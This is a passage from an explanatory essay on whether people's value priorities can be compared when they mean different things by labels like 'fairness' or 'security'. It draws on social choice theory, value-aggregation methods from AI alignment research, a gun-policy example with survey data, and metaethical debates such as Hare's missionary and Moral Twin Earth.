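# Can people's value priorities be compared when they mean different things by the same values?

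## What is compared when two people rank their values

In psychology and ethics, a value is a deeply held belief about what is important or desirable, such as security, fairness, freedom or sustainability. People judge actions by their values. Most people hold several values and treat some as more important than others, and much research depends on comparing these priorities. Survey researchers compare the priorities of whole countries. Governments want to know what their citizens care about before they write policy. Computer scientists who work on value alignment, the task of making AI systems act on the moral values people want to uphold, try to merge many people's priorities into one model. All of this work assumes that people who rank the same value mean the same thing by it.

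### Labels, interpretations and value systems

Suppose two flatmates, Marta and Jonas, have to decide who cleans. Marta is at home all week, while Jonas travels for work and sleeps at the flat about half the time. They see three options: an equal rota, with the same hours for each; a proportional rota, with hours based on nights spent in the flat; and a paid cleaner. Both say that fairness matters more to them than thrift. But *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that fairness can favour "balanced give & take" or "equal distribution of workload". Marta means equal workload, while Jonas means give and take.

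"Fairness" is a value label here. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) builds its formal model on the same idea, treating each value as a label that gets a particular meaning only in a specific domain, such as housework. A person's interpretation of the label is what they take it to favour.

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, model an interpretation of a value as a pair of scoring functions, which they call judgement functions. For a value *v*, an action *a* and a context *c*, *v*⁺(*a*, *c*) is the score for doing the action and *v*⁻(*a*, *c*) is the score for not doing it, both from −1 to 1. For benevolence at the scene of a road accident, helping has a positive score and not helping has a negative one. The two scores must satisfy *v*⁺ · *v*⁻ ≤ 0, so they cannot both be positive or both be negative. Other papers use the term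 "grounding" instead of interpretation and an ordering of actions instead of numbers.

A value preference is a person's ranking or weighting of values against one another. Values and a preference over them form a value system, which Abia and colleagues write as ⟨*V*, ≽⟩, where *V* is the set of values and ≽ is the preference relation. In this model, judgement functions define each value, so *V* includes the interpretations of the values, not only the words for them.

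With invented scores for doing each action, and weights of 0.8 for fairness and 0.2 for thrift, the flatmates look like this:

| Option | Fairness (Marta) | Fairness (Jonas) | Thrift (both) | Overall, Marta | Overall, Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rota | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Proportional rota | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Paid cleaner | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

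The overall scores come from adding up one person's values. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call this kind of step value aggregation and distinguish it from social aggregation, which combines the judgements of different people. From here on, "aggregation" means social aggregation by a rule that takes the value systems of *n* people and returns one consensus value system for the group.

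A value system for a whole city could be useful in participatory budgeting, where residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a public budget, but few take part. Abia and colleagues report that Paris, whose scheme counts as one of the most successful, had 137,622 participants in 2023, around 6.5% of the population. A city-wide value system could represent the people who did not vote, provided that it describes what they value.

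### Arrow's common alternatives

Social choice theory studies how to combine people's rankings. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or preferences, into collective outputs. One of its central questions is how a group can choose a winner from a given set of options. This question assumes that the options are already settled, and that assumption is what matters here.

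The economist Kenneth Arrow put the theory into its modern form. His *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) starts from a set of alternatives *x*, *y*, *z* and so on. When the chooser is a society, each alternative is a social state, a complete description of who has which goods, who does how much work, and what the community does collectively, such as erecting statues. Person *i* has an ordering *R*ᵢ of these states. The ordering must be complete, so that *i* can compare any two states, and transitive, so that if *i* ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then *i* ranks *x* at least as high as *z*. A social welfare function is a rule that assigns one social ordering *R* to every set of individual orderings *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ.

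Arrow's theorem applies to rules that combine people's orderings of at least three alternatives into a social ordering, where people may order the alternatives in any way they like. If such a rule always produces a complete and transitive social ordering, responds positively to what people want, and decides between any two alternatives based only on people's views of those two, it must fix some outcome in advance or make one person a dictator.

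Arrow lets people order social states by whatever standards they deem relevant. A status-seeker might look only at relative income, and a believer in equality at how evenly the society spreads income. Their orderings may well be opposite, but the social state *x* is the same distribution of goods for both of them, and Arrow's notation puts the subscript *i* only on the ordering *R*, never on *x*.

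Arrow's use of the word "values" can mislead here. He uses it for a person's ordering of social states, which already reflects the person's reasons, including standards of equity. He contrasts values with "tastes", which cover only the person's own consumption. People in his model therefore rank states of society, not values such as fairness and thrift.

### Rankings of labels and rankings of pairs

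Mathematically, values can take the place of the social states in Arrow's framework. Abia and colleagues note that if everyone submits a complete ranking of values, a standard method such as the Kemeny rule will find a consensus. The rule picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the submitted rankings. Marta and Jonas both put fairness above thrift, so the rule returns that ranking, with no disagreements.

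The same count can be made for the three cleaning options. Marta ranks the equal rota first, the cleaner second and the proportional rota third. Jonas ranks them in the reverse order, so they disagree on all three pairs. By this method, they agree perfectly in their values but disagree completely about what to do.

Abia and colleagues argue that people's value preferences "do not operate over a shared set of moral values", because the judgement functions that give a value its meaning and its role in decisions can differ from person to person. Ordinary preference aggregation, which treats values merely as options to be ranked, is therefore not enough. In their example, two people both put security first but disagree about guns. A person can match the group's consensus ranking exactly and still feel unrepresented by it, because the values in that ranking mean something different to them.

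The point is easier to see in symbols. Let *L* be the set of labels, the same for everyone, and let *I*ᵢ(*l*) be person *i*'s interpretation of label *l*, that is, the scores *i* gives to every action in every context under that label. A ranking of labels is an ordering of *L*. What person *i* has in mind, however, is an ordering of pairs:

*P*ᵢ = { (*l*, *I*ᵢ(*l*)) : *l* ∈ *L* }

Two people order the same set only if *I*₁(*l*) = *I*₂(*l*) for every label. Marta's and Jonas's sets share the thrift pair, but each contains a fairness pair that the other lacks. Dropping the second member of every pair makes the two rankings identical, but only because it removes the difference between them.

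Pooling the pairs gives three items: Marta's fairness, Jonas's fairness, and thrift. Marta has ranked two of them and Jonas a different two, so neither has supplied the complete ordering that Arrow's framework requires. To complete the orderings, one would have to ask each of them where the other's kind of fairness belongs. If both put it below thrift, their full rankings would be exact opposites. A ranking of labels does not record where each person places the other's kind of fairness, and proposals to split a contested label into several depend on collecting that information.

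No two people would give every action the same score, so the most anyone could expect to find is a shared vocabulary, a set of labels that everyone interprets in nearly the same way. The technical papers differ in how strongly they state its importance. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a consensual grounding "necessary" for interpreting and comparing agents' value systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* claims only that a common conceptualisation makes meaningful comparison easier.

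Shared meanings are necessary for one kind of comparison but not for another. Both papers define a person's value system as an ordering of actions or other entities, built up from the person's interpretations of values. Two such orderings cover the same entities, so we can compare them as Arrow would, whatever the people mean by their words. But we can't tell from the orderings alone why they differ. Marta and Jonas might rank the cleaning options differently because they weigh fairness and thrift differently, or because they mean different things by fairness, and only a comparison at the level of values could distinguish these explanations. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) likewise lists divergent preferences and divergent interpretations as separate reasons why a single consensus may represent people badly.

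Ranking the options and ignoring values is often a good approach for a single decision. But a ranking of three ways to get a flat cleaned doesn't help a group decide how to split the heating bill, whereas a value system should apply to both decisions. And in a participatory budget, the people whose values the city wants to represent never ranked the proposals.

Modellers have to choose, even if they don't discuss it, between personal judgements, which keep each individual's interpretation of the values, and universal judgements, which impose one interpretation on everybody. Abia and colleagues describe preferences as "directly comparable" under universal judgements and "not directly comparable" under personal ones.

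### Trade-offs, common units and shared meanings

Philosophers and economists have long argued about comparing values, but mostly about other questions, such as whether one person's values can be traded off against each other or whether two people's strengths of preference have a common unit. Both are easy to confuse with the question of whether two people are ranking the same things.

**Trade-offs within one person.** The difficulty of weighing one value against another is usually called incommensurability, which literally means the lack of a common measure. Philosophers use the word for several ideas. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping it for cases where no cardinal scale, and so no common unit, measures both values. Nobody can say, for example, that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure. Chang separates this from the idea that a gain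 in one value cannot make up for a loss in another, as when a thrilling job takes someone far from their friends. She also stresses that values without a common unit may still allow a ranking. A person can list priorities in order without knowing how far apart they are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses a more demanding definition, on which two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Its standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but to many people it does not seem better. Some philosophers think this shows a real gap in the ranking, some think it shows only that the word "better" is vague, and Chang thinks the two careers stand in a further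 relation, being "on a par".

All of this can arise for one person alone. The encyclopedia entry also notes that philosophers often treat a comparison as having three places: *A* compared with *B* with respect to *V*, where *V* might be financial stability. Philosophers debating incommensurability take *V* as settled and ask what follows for *A* and *B*. But when Marta and Jonas compare the rotas "with respect to fairness", they each use a different *V*.

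**A common unit between people.** Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) traces the dispute over comparing utility between people through twentieth-century economics. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that such comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote in 1938. Arrow followed the consensus that the comparisons have no meaning, and so restated the impossibility theorem as a result about what happens when they are excluded.

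Sen rejects the exclusion of comparisons between people. People have little trouble accepting that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, and they don't need an exact scale for everyone's feelings to do so. Sen calls this kind of inexact comparison partial comparability. Formal results support him. Arrow's impossibility still holds if we measure how strongly each person prefers things but don't compare people. Adding even ordinal comparisons between people, which show who is better off but not by how much, is enough to escape it.

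Sen then asks "interpersonal comparison of what?", by which he means which measure of advantage an evaluator should use: happiness, income, the general-purpose resources that John Rawls called primary goods, or, as Sen prefers, a person's capability to live well. This question differs from the flatmates' problem, though it sounds similar, because the evaluator applies one measure, with one meaning, to everyone.

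**Shared meaning.** Suppose the flatmates have solved both of these problems. Each can trade values at an exact rate, one point of fairness for four points of thrift, and everyone accepts that a point on Marta's overall scale counts for as much as a point on Jonas's. They can now add their scores. The equal and proportional rotas each get 0.6, and the cleaner gets −0.08, so they can rule out the cleaner and toss a coin between the rotas.

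A common unit does not settle whether Marta and Jonas have the same priorities. They each give fairness a weight of 0.8, and the common unit makes those weights equal in size, but they are still weights on different things because Marta and Jonas mean different things by fairness. Two other people might mean the same things by fairness and thrift, and score every option identically for both, yet have no rate of exchange because neither can say how much money a little more fairness is worth.

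The closest parallel in the philosophical literature is a use of "incommensurable" that Chang sets aside as belonging mostly to the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to scientific theories whose concepts overlap too little for either theory to be used to judge the other. For example, an Aristotelian explains a rock's roll downhill by the purpose of its matter, and a Newtonian explains it by gravitational force. The flatmates' problem doesn't require such a large gap between concepts. Marta understands what Jonas means by fairness and could fill in his column of the table for him, but she disagrees with him about what fairness requires.

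## Two citizens who both put security first

In an example from Abia and colleagues, two people, here called Wade and Irene, both put security first. Wade wants widespread firearm ownership so that people can protect themselves, while Irene wants strict gun control to reduce gun violence. A city that wants one value system to represent them both has to decide what security means, but their interpretations support opposite gun policies.

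### The nearest consensus

Abia and colleagues found only one published method for combining value systems when people interpret the values differently. The method, from *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* by Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), starts from a list of value labels and a list of actions, both the same for everyone. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) state this assumption in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* and conclude that the lists need no aggregating. Each person *i* then supplies two tables of numbers.

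The first table, *J*ᵢ, contains the person's interpretations of the values. It uses the same pairs of scores from −1 to 1 as Abia and colleagues, with *J*ᵢ⁺[*v*, *a*] for doing action *a* and *J*ᵢ⁻[*v*, *a*] for not doing it. The second table, *P*ᵢ, shows how strongly the person prefers one value to another. The entry *P*ᵢ[*u*, *v*] runs from 0 to 1 and gives the strength of the preference for value *u* over value *v*, with 0.5 for indifference. Someone who moderately prefers environmental protection to economic development might enter 0.75.

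The method then looks for the consensus tables *J*ₛ and *P*ₛ that lie closest to everyone's tables. It measures closeness with two formulas:

*U*(*J*) = ( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σᵥ Σₐ ( |*J*ᵢ⁺[*v*, *a*] − *J*ₛ⁺[*v*, *a*]|^*p* + |*J*ᵢ⁻[*v*, *a*] − *J*ₛ⁻[*v*, *a*]|^*p* ) )^(1/*p*)

*U*(*P*) = ( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σᵤ Σᵥ |*P*ᵢ[*u*, *v*] − *P*ₛ[*u*, *v*]|^*p* )^(1/*p*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the influence of person *i*, which we can set to 1 for everybody. The first step finds the *J*ₛ that minimizes *U*(*J*), and the second finds the *P*ₛ that minimizes *U*(*P*). Lera-Leri and colleagues regard separating the steps as an advantage, because each step can use a different *p*. But it also means that the second formula contains no interpretations, so the consensus on preferences would be the same whatever people meant by the values.

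The parameter *p*, which can be any number from 1 upwards, controls how much large disagreements count. Suppose 999 people in a city of 1,000 score some action at +0.8 and one person scores it at −0.8. With *p* = 1, the method adds up the plain distances and returns the median, 0.8, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. With *p* = 2, it returns the mean, about 0.798. As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest distance matters, so the result is the egalitarian solution, the midpoint between the two extremes, which is 0 here.

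Abia and colleagues recommend a high *p* when a minority has a lot at stake, as when a city considers replacing stairs with ramps. But a high *p* also makes it easy to cheat. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that a single false report can greatly change the egalitarian result. In the city of 1,000, the lone −0.8 might come from someone who is lying.

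### Running it on Wade and Irene

Suppose Wade and Irene both prefer security to liberty at 0.9. They also agree that gun ownership scores +0.5 under liberty. Under security, Wade scores it at +0.8 and Irene at −0.8. (All these numbers are invented.)

The preference step is trivial. Both submitted 0.9, so the consensus is 0.9 for every *p*, at a distance of zero from both of them. For the interpretation step, let *x* be the consensus score for gun ownership under security:

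- With *p* = 1, the distance is |0.8 − *x*| + |−0.8 − *x*|. This equals 1.6 for every *x* between −0.8 and 0.8, so all of those scores are equally good.
- With *p* = 2, the sum of squares is (0.8 − *x*)² + (−0.8 − *x*)² = 1.28 + 2*x*², which is smallest at *x* = 0.
- With *p* = ∞, the larger of the two distances is 0.8 + |*x*|, which is also smallest at *x* = 0.

At *p* = 1 the software has to pick a score. Lera-Leri and colleagues solve this case by linear programming. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, stops at a corner of the set of solutions, so it would return either Wade's score or Irene's, and the choice would be arbitrary. It could also return positive scores both for owning a gun and for not owning one, which the model of Abia and colleagues does not allow. More people would break the tie, but at *p* = 1 even a narrow majority would determine the score.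 If 51% of a city agreed with Wade and 49% with Irene, the result would be +0.8 at *p* = 1 and 0.016 at *p* = 2.

A score of 0 means that gun ownership neither promotes nor harms security, which neither Wade nor Irene believes. Two people who thought guns were irrelevant to security would also get 0. Only the distance left over at the minimum distinguishes the two pairs, and it is not part of the consensus value system. For *p* = 2, that distance is √1.28, or about 1.13, for Wade and Irene and zero for the other pair.

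If 0.9 and 0.1 are the weights on security and liberty, as in the flatmates' table, Wade's overall score for gun ownership is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, and Irene's is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.67. The consensus score at *p* = 2 is 0 + 0.05 = 0.05, which is very slightly in favour of guns. All of it comes from liberty, so security has no effect on the joint score even though both citizens think gun ownership is mainly a question of security.

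Abia Alonso (2025), who led the paper with the gun example, made a similar objection in a master's thesis, arguing that the method combines people's interpretations separately from their preferences although the two are closely related. It produces an in-between version of security that people "wouldn't have considered important for this action" and assigns it the priority they gave to something else.

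As a verdict on guns, 0.05 is reasonable. One citizen is strongly for and one strongly against, so a score near zero fairly describes the deadlock, and the average of their overall scores is also 0.05. For some uses, Abia and colleagues propose judging a consensus only by the decisions it leads to, and by that standard this one is acceptable. But the city wanted more than a vote on guns, and the consensus gives the wrong explanation for the result. Anyone reading it would conclude that the city cares most about security and sees no connection between security and guns.

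No choice of *p* would help. The parameter decides how much outliers count, and Wade and Irene are equally far from any middle.

### Cutting the label in two

Suppose the city replaces the word "security" with two labels, "armed self-protection" and "fewer weapons". Everyone accepts that gun ownership scores +0.8 under the first and −0.8 under the second. Wade moves all the weight he gave to security onto armed self-protection, and Irene moves all of hers onto fewer weapons.

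| | Armed self-protection | Liberty | Fewer weapons | Overall score for gun ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for gun ownership | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.8 | |
| Wade's weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Irene's weights | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.67 |
| Average weights | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Wade's and Irene's overall scores are the same as before, so neither has changed their mind about guns. But Wade now ranks armed self-protection first, liberty second and fewer weapons third, while Irene ranks them in reverse. By the Kemeny rule's count of pairwise disagreements, they agreed on the only pair in the first list and disagree on all three pairs in the second. A researcher measuring agreement on values would have reported complete consensus with the first list and complete polarisation with the second.

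As with the flatmates, how much Wade and Irene disagree depends on where each ranks the other's kind of security. If Wade saw some good in fewer weapons and ranked it second, above liberty, and Irene likewise ranked armed self-protection second, they would disagree on only one of the three pairs. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) similarly divide security into "personal security" and "public security" in *Finding Our Moral Values*, a later version of the paper with the gun example. They expect supporters of gun control to prefer public security and supporters of gun ownership to prefer personal security.

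Splitting a label can also create agreement. Imagine two neighbours who both rank street lighting first, liberty second and surveillance cameras third. If the first uses "security" to mean street lighting and the second uses it to mean cameras, the first will put security above liberty and the second will put it below. They will seem to disagree until we ask about lighting and cameras separately.

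Even splitting a value that nobody disputes can change the result. Replacing "liberty" with freedom of speech, freedom of movement and freedom of worship gives five labels and ten pairs. If Wade and Irene both rank the three freedoms in that order, they agree on the three pairs made up of freedoms and disagree on the other seven. Their rate of agreement rises from zero to 30%, although their views on guns are no closer than before.

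So a figure for how far people agree in their values means little without the list of labels and some reason for dividing the values that way. But the average overall score for gun ownership is 0.05 with either list. The split still improves the explanation, because the average weights now show two opposed values of equal importance, while the original consensus had one value with no bearing on the question.

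### Do they disagree about security or about guns?

Wade and Irene may mean the same thing by security, a low risk of violent injury, and disagree about whether guns lower that risk. So far, this section has treated them as meaning different things by it.

A single score can't tell these apart. To see why, break the score into two parts. Let *π*ᵢ(*o* | *a*) be the probability that person *i* gives to outcome *o* if people do action *a*, and let *m*ᵢ(*o*) be how well outcome *o* fits what *i* means by security. A natural way to score the action is then

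*J*ᵢ⁺[security, *a*] = Σₒ *π*ᵢ(*o* | *a*) · *m*ᵢ(*o*)

Only *m* has to do with meaning. Suppose a town can turn out either safe or dangerous, and both citizens set *m* at +1 for safe and −1 for dangerous. Wade thinks a town where most people own guns has a 90% chance of being safe, so his score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Irene thinks the chance is 10%, so hers is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. These are the scores from the example, even though Wade and Irene mean exactly the same thing by security.

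The same scores could come from people who agree about every effect of guns. Both might think that widespread ownership makes households better able to fight off an intruder and also leads to more shootings. If Wade counts the first as security and Irene counts the second, they will again give +0.8 and −0.8, this time because they mean different things by "security".

Survey evidence on guns fits both stories. A Pew survey from the summer of 2023, which WHRO (2024) discussed with one of Pew's researchers, found Americans evenly divided. According to Pew Research Center's *Gun Violence Widely Viewed as a Major – and Growing – National Problem*, 49% of US adults thought gun ownership increases safety by allowing law-abiding citizens to protect themselves, and 49% thought it reduces safety by giving too many people access to firearms and increasing misuse. Both answers concern safety and make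 opposite predictions about it, which looks like a disagreement about facts. But the first answer is about what armed citizens can do for themselves and the second is about misuse across a population, and those could be two ideas of what safety is. (The survey also complicates a remark in Abia Alonso's thesis, which contrasts the US with Europe as having opposite understandings of security when it comes to carrying firearms. The US on its own is split down the middle.)

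A third explanation is that people live in different places. Pew Research Center found that 65% of rural residents thought gun ownership does more to increase safety than to reduce it, compared with 51% of suburban residents and 34% of urban ones. It seems unlikely that these groups mean different things by "safety". A gun might have different effects in a farmhouse, which may be far from the nearest police station, than in a block of flats. In the model of Abia and colleagues, a score depends on the context as well as the action, so a farmer and a flat-dweller could interpret safety in the same way and still answer differently if the survey didn't name a context. This evidence is only suggestive, because rural and urban Americans also differ in their politics.

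Lera-Leri and colleagues' illustration of differing interpretations has the same weakness. Their example is respect at a funeral, where Western cultures favour wearing black and Asian cultures may favour white. But mourners in both places might say that respect means following the local custom. If so, they mean the same thing by respect but have different customs.

In the formal model, Wade and Irene hold different values of security by definition, because the scores define the value and their scores differ. That definition is too broad, since under it two doctors who want the same patient to recover but disagree about whether a drug works would hold different values of health. In the ordinary sense of "value", Wade and Irene hold different values of security only if they would still score guns differently after agreeing about what guns do. Abia and colleagues state that people's preferences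 do not range over a shared set of values, but the gun example supports this only if the disagreement is not simply factual.

One way to find out is to ask Wade whether gun ownership would still promote security if it led to more people being shot. PsyPost's *Rising number of Americans report owning firearms for protection* quotes a researcher, Ward, who maintains that more gun carrying raises a population's risk of gun-related harm, even when people carry for defense. If Wade would lower his score once convinced of this, then his score depended on a belief about the effects of guns, and he may well mean the same thing by "security" as Irene. If he would accept Ward's point and keep his +0.8, because security to him is being able to defend himself, then they mean different things. Answers aren't always this easy to sort, and philosophers have long argued over what shows that two people mean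 the same thing by a moral word.

The two cases call for different treatment. If the disagreement is factual, averaging +0.8 and −0.8 means assuming that the truth lies in the middle, and it would be more sensible to look at the evidence on guns. Splitting the label would also be a mistake in that case, because "armed self-protection" and "fewer weapons" would be two proposed means to the same end, and their reversed rankings would make a dispute about crime look like a conflict of values.

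### What a city could do about it

Abia and colleagues discuss several ways to proceed when citizens interpret a value differently, starting with the choice between personal and universal judgements. With personal judgements, researchers can use a label like "security" without first settling what it means, but they have to estimate each citizen's scores as well as their preferences. With universal judgements, they only have to estimate the preferences, but they first have to find scores that everyone can accept.

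Abia and colleagues advise using personal judgements when interpretations differ only slightly. That seems right, because if two people score an action at 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.7 misrepresents neither of them much. But the city has to know beforehand that its citizens' interpretations are this close, and Abia and colleagues assume that preliminary surveys have shown it.

For opposed interpretations, including the dispute over guns, they recommend universal judgements. This is much harder to accept, because whoever sets the score decides the question before looking at anybody's preferences. Suppose the city declares that gun ownership scores +0.8 under security. Irene said she prefers security to liberty at 0.9, so guns now get an overall score of 0.77 in her value system, instead of her own −0.67. If the city picks −0.8, the same thing happens to Wade in the other direction.

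The procedure would be fairer if the city announced its definition and asked everyone to rank the values again. Irene might rank security last once she heard that it meant an armed population. Abia Alonso and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty in the later version, where they write that people with views this far apart would first have to agree on a definition. That is a lot to ask, and a city that managed it would already have solved most of the original problem.

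Universal judgements make more sense where a value has a measurable criterion that few people would dispute. Abia and colleagues give the example of choosing a driving route, where security can be measured by the risk on each road and sustainability by fuel efficiency. A government also has to use universal judgements, imposing one interpretation on everyone, when it has survey data on which values its citizens prefer but none on how they interpret them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* likewise gives a whole society one interpretation of each value and lets only the rankings differ between groups.

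Splitting the label is the better option when people mean different things by it, but it's hard to do well because the new labels need interpreting too. The three texts Abia Alonso contributed to propose "public" and "private" security, "public" and "personal" security, and "collective" and "private" security. Wade could object to all of these. He may think that armed citizens deter criminals and so protect the public, and Irene may think that a gun in the house endangers the people who live there. Then they would disagree about both personal and public security, and the city would have two contested labels instead of one.

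"Armed self-protection" and "fewer weapons" avoid this because they nearly name the action itself, but that also makes them of little use for any other decision. Wade and Irene might both give police patrols, street lighting and better door locks high scores under security. None of these fits either new label, so the city would need a third label for the kind of security they share. If it kept splitting labels until nobody could disagree about what any of them favoured, it might end up with one label per action, which would be a ranking of actions and not a value system. Long lists are also hard to rank, since five labels make 10 pairs to compare and 20 labels make 190.

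Abia and colleagues also propose leaving out values whose interpretations are too far apart. The city would set a threshold on some measure of spread, such as the variance, and the consensus would cover only the values below it. The two citizens' scores for security, +0.8 and −0.8, have a variance of 0.64, so a threshold of, say, 0.25 would exclude it. Liberty would stay in because both citizens gave it the same score. It would then carry all the weight, even though both citizens put it far below security, and the consensus score for gun ownership would rise from 0.05 to 0.5.

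The result also depends on which actions the city includes. If guns were one of ten actions and the two citizens agreed about the other nine, the average variance for security would be 0.064, and security would pass the same threshold even though they still disagreed about guns. The later version of the paper leaves this proposal out. A more cautious proposal might work, in which the city keeps security, publishes the scores people agree on, and marks gun ownership as unresolved. That would at least be honest, but it would give no guidance on guns.

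The last option is to allow more than one consensus. Liscio and colleagues suggested this for populations that cluster around different positions, where one consensus "might not be representative of any individual". *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* turns the suggestion into a method. Each person sets a limit on how far a group's scores and weights may be from their own, and people form groups within those limits. Wade's and Irene's scores for guns are 1.6 apart. With a limit below that, they stay in separate groups, and each group's consensus is its only member's value system. With a higher limit, they can form one group, and their consensus score for guns is 0 again.

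The number of groups therefore depends heavily on the limits. Among 876 participants in a Dutch consultation on energy policy, the method produced 45 groups under the tightest of four limits, many of them with a single member, and 8, 3 and 1 as the limits loosened. Having more groups describes people more accurately but is less useful as a summary. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* suggests that a municipality could offer different policies in different areas if like-minded people live near one another, and Pew's rural and urban figures suggest that they do to some extent on guns. But people can carry guns from one area to another, and a city that needs one rule for everybody still has to choose between Wade's group and Irene's.

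## Hare's missionary: different values or different meanings of one word

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book. The book lists the islanders' word for "good", which by a fluke is also "good". The translation is correct, because the islanders use the word to commend people and things in general, just as English speakers do. But they apply it to fierce men who own a lot of scalps, and the missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle. (The cannibals are a colonial cliché. Two peoples who admired thrift and lavish hospitality would serve the argument equally well.)

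Hare's missionary and the cannibals may disagree about who is good, or they may use one word for two different things. Much of moral philosophy depends on which it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites Sextus Empiricus, an ancient sceptic who observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. But these two people disagree only if they mean the same thing by "good". Otherwise they are like a Briton and an American who argue about whether footballers wear helmets while meaning different sports by "football".

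### Commending as the shared meaning

People call a strawberry good because it is sweet and a car good because it is reliable. The features differ, but in both cases people are commending the thing. Hare called this commending the evaluative meaning of "good" and distinguished it from the word's descriptive meaning, which comes from the features speakers look for.

Hare uses the missionary's story to argue that the evaluative meaning of "good" is primary. If the features of what people call good fixed the word's meaning instead, the English "good" would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' "good" would mean "productive of maximum scalps" (Hare, quoted in Plunkett and Sundell 2013, *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*). The missionary could then call a peaceful man good without contradicting anything the islanders believe. Hare thinks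 that the two sides plainly do contradict each other, and infers that they mean the same thing by "good". He concludes that the word's meaning lies in the desire-like attitude it expresses, a view known as non-cognitivism.

Hare worried throughout his life about whether different cultures and generations could communicate about morals, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*. If the meaning of "good" is separate from the criteria for applying it, people can share the meaning and argue about the criteria.

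Even the criteria for "good" can't differ without limit. Philippa Foot objected in the 1950s that people can't commend just anything. If a people called a man good because he clasped and unclasped his hands, and could give no further reason, we would doubt that their word meant "good" at all. The islanders escape this objection only because we can guess what they admire in a man with many scalps, such as courage or success in war.

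Most other value words leave much less room for such differences. Hare noted that for words like "tidy" and "industrious", the descriptive meaning comes first. The same is true of "security" and "fairness". Commending an unlocked house doesn't make it secure. Marta and Jonas, the flatmates with the cleaning rota, both commend whatever they call fair, yet they score the rotas in opposite ways. Hare's account explains why their argument isn't empty, since each is urging the other to live by a certain rule, but it doesn't give them a common interpretation of fairness.

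### Moral Twin Earth

Hare's islanders might believe, for instance, that scalps bring rain, in which case the two sides might disagree about rain rather than goodness. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, devised a case in which such background beliefs are easier to control for. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Visitors from Earth might at first argue with the locals about whether a glass of H₂O was "water", but they would drop the argument once everyone knew the chemistry, because the two peoples use the word for different liquids.

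Horgan and Timmons wanted to refute a kind of moral realism on which moral facts are natural facts. As *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, anyone who holds this view must explain how moral words come to refer to natural properties. One explanation is that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's praise and blame. If people on Earth praise acts because they maximize happiness, then "right" refers to maximizing happiness. The people of Moral Twin Earth praise and blame one another much as we do, but a different property, such as obedience to certain duties, regulates what they praise. On this explanation, their word "right" refers to that property instead.

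Suppose that breaking a certain promise would make people slightly happier overall. The Earthling says breaking it is right and the Twin Earthling denies this, although they agree about all the effects. On the naturalist's account, both speak the truth and have nothing to argue about, as with the word "water". Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the Earthling and the Twin Earthling seem to disagree about whether to keep the promise. They conclude that the account is false for moral words.

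According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the objection refutes every version of naturalist realism it applies to. Others have disputed almost every step of it. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the example lacks detail and loses its intuitive force once someone fills it in. He also suggests that realists could give a naturalist account of most moral judgements and treat only the last "ought" before action as expressing an attitude. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling would then conflict when deciding what to do, even if they used "right" to refer to different properties.

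A blunter reply is that the two peoples only seem to disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several critics recommend this reply. Jorn Sonderholm tried in 2013 to explain away the intuition that they disagree, and Horgan and Timmons defended it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The blunt reply may do less damage to realism than it seems to, because each group could be right about the property its own word picks out. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Sharon Street's argument that other communities' evaluative words could have picked out other properties, with no independent standard to decide whose sense of "good" is better. Timothy Williamson asks in reply why this would stop both groups from stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind.

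That might satisfy a realist, but it would be a problem for anyone hoping to compare the two peoples' values, because each would be right about a different subject. The intuition that they disagree is strong, but I don't think it settles the matter either way, because it leaves open what they disagree about. They might disagree about a single property of rightness, about what to do, or about which property deserves the name "right".

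### A concept that people share by arguing about it

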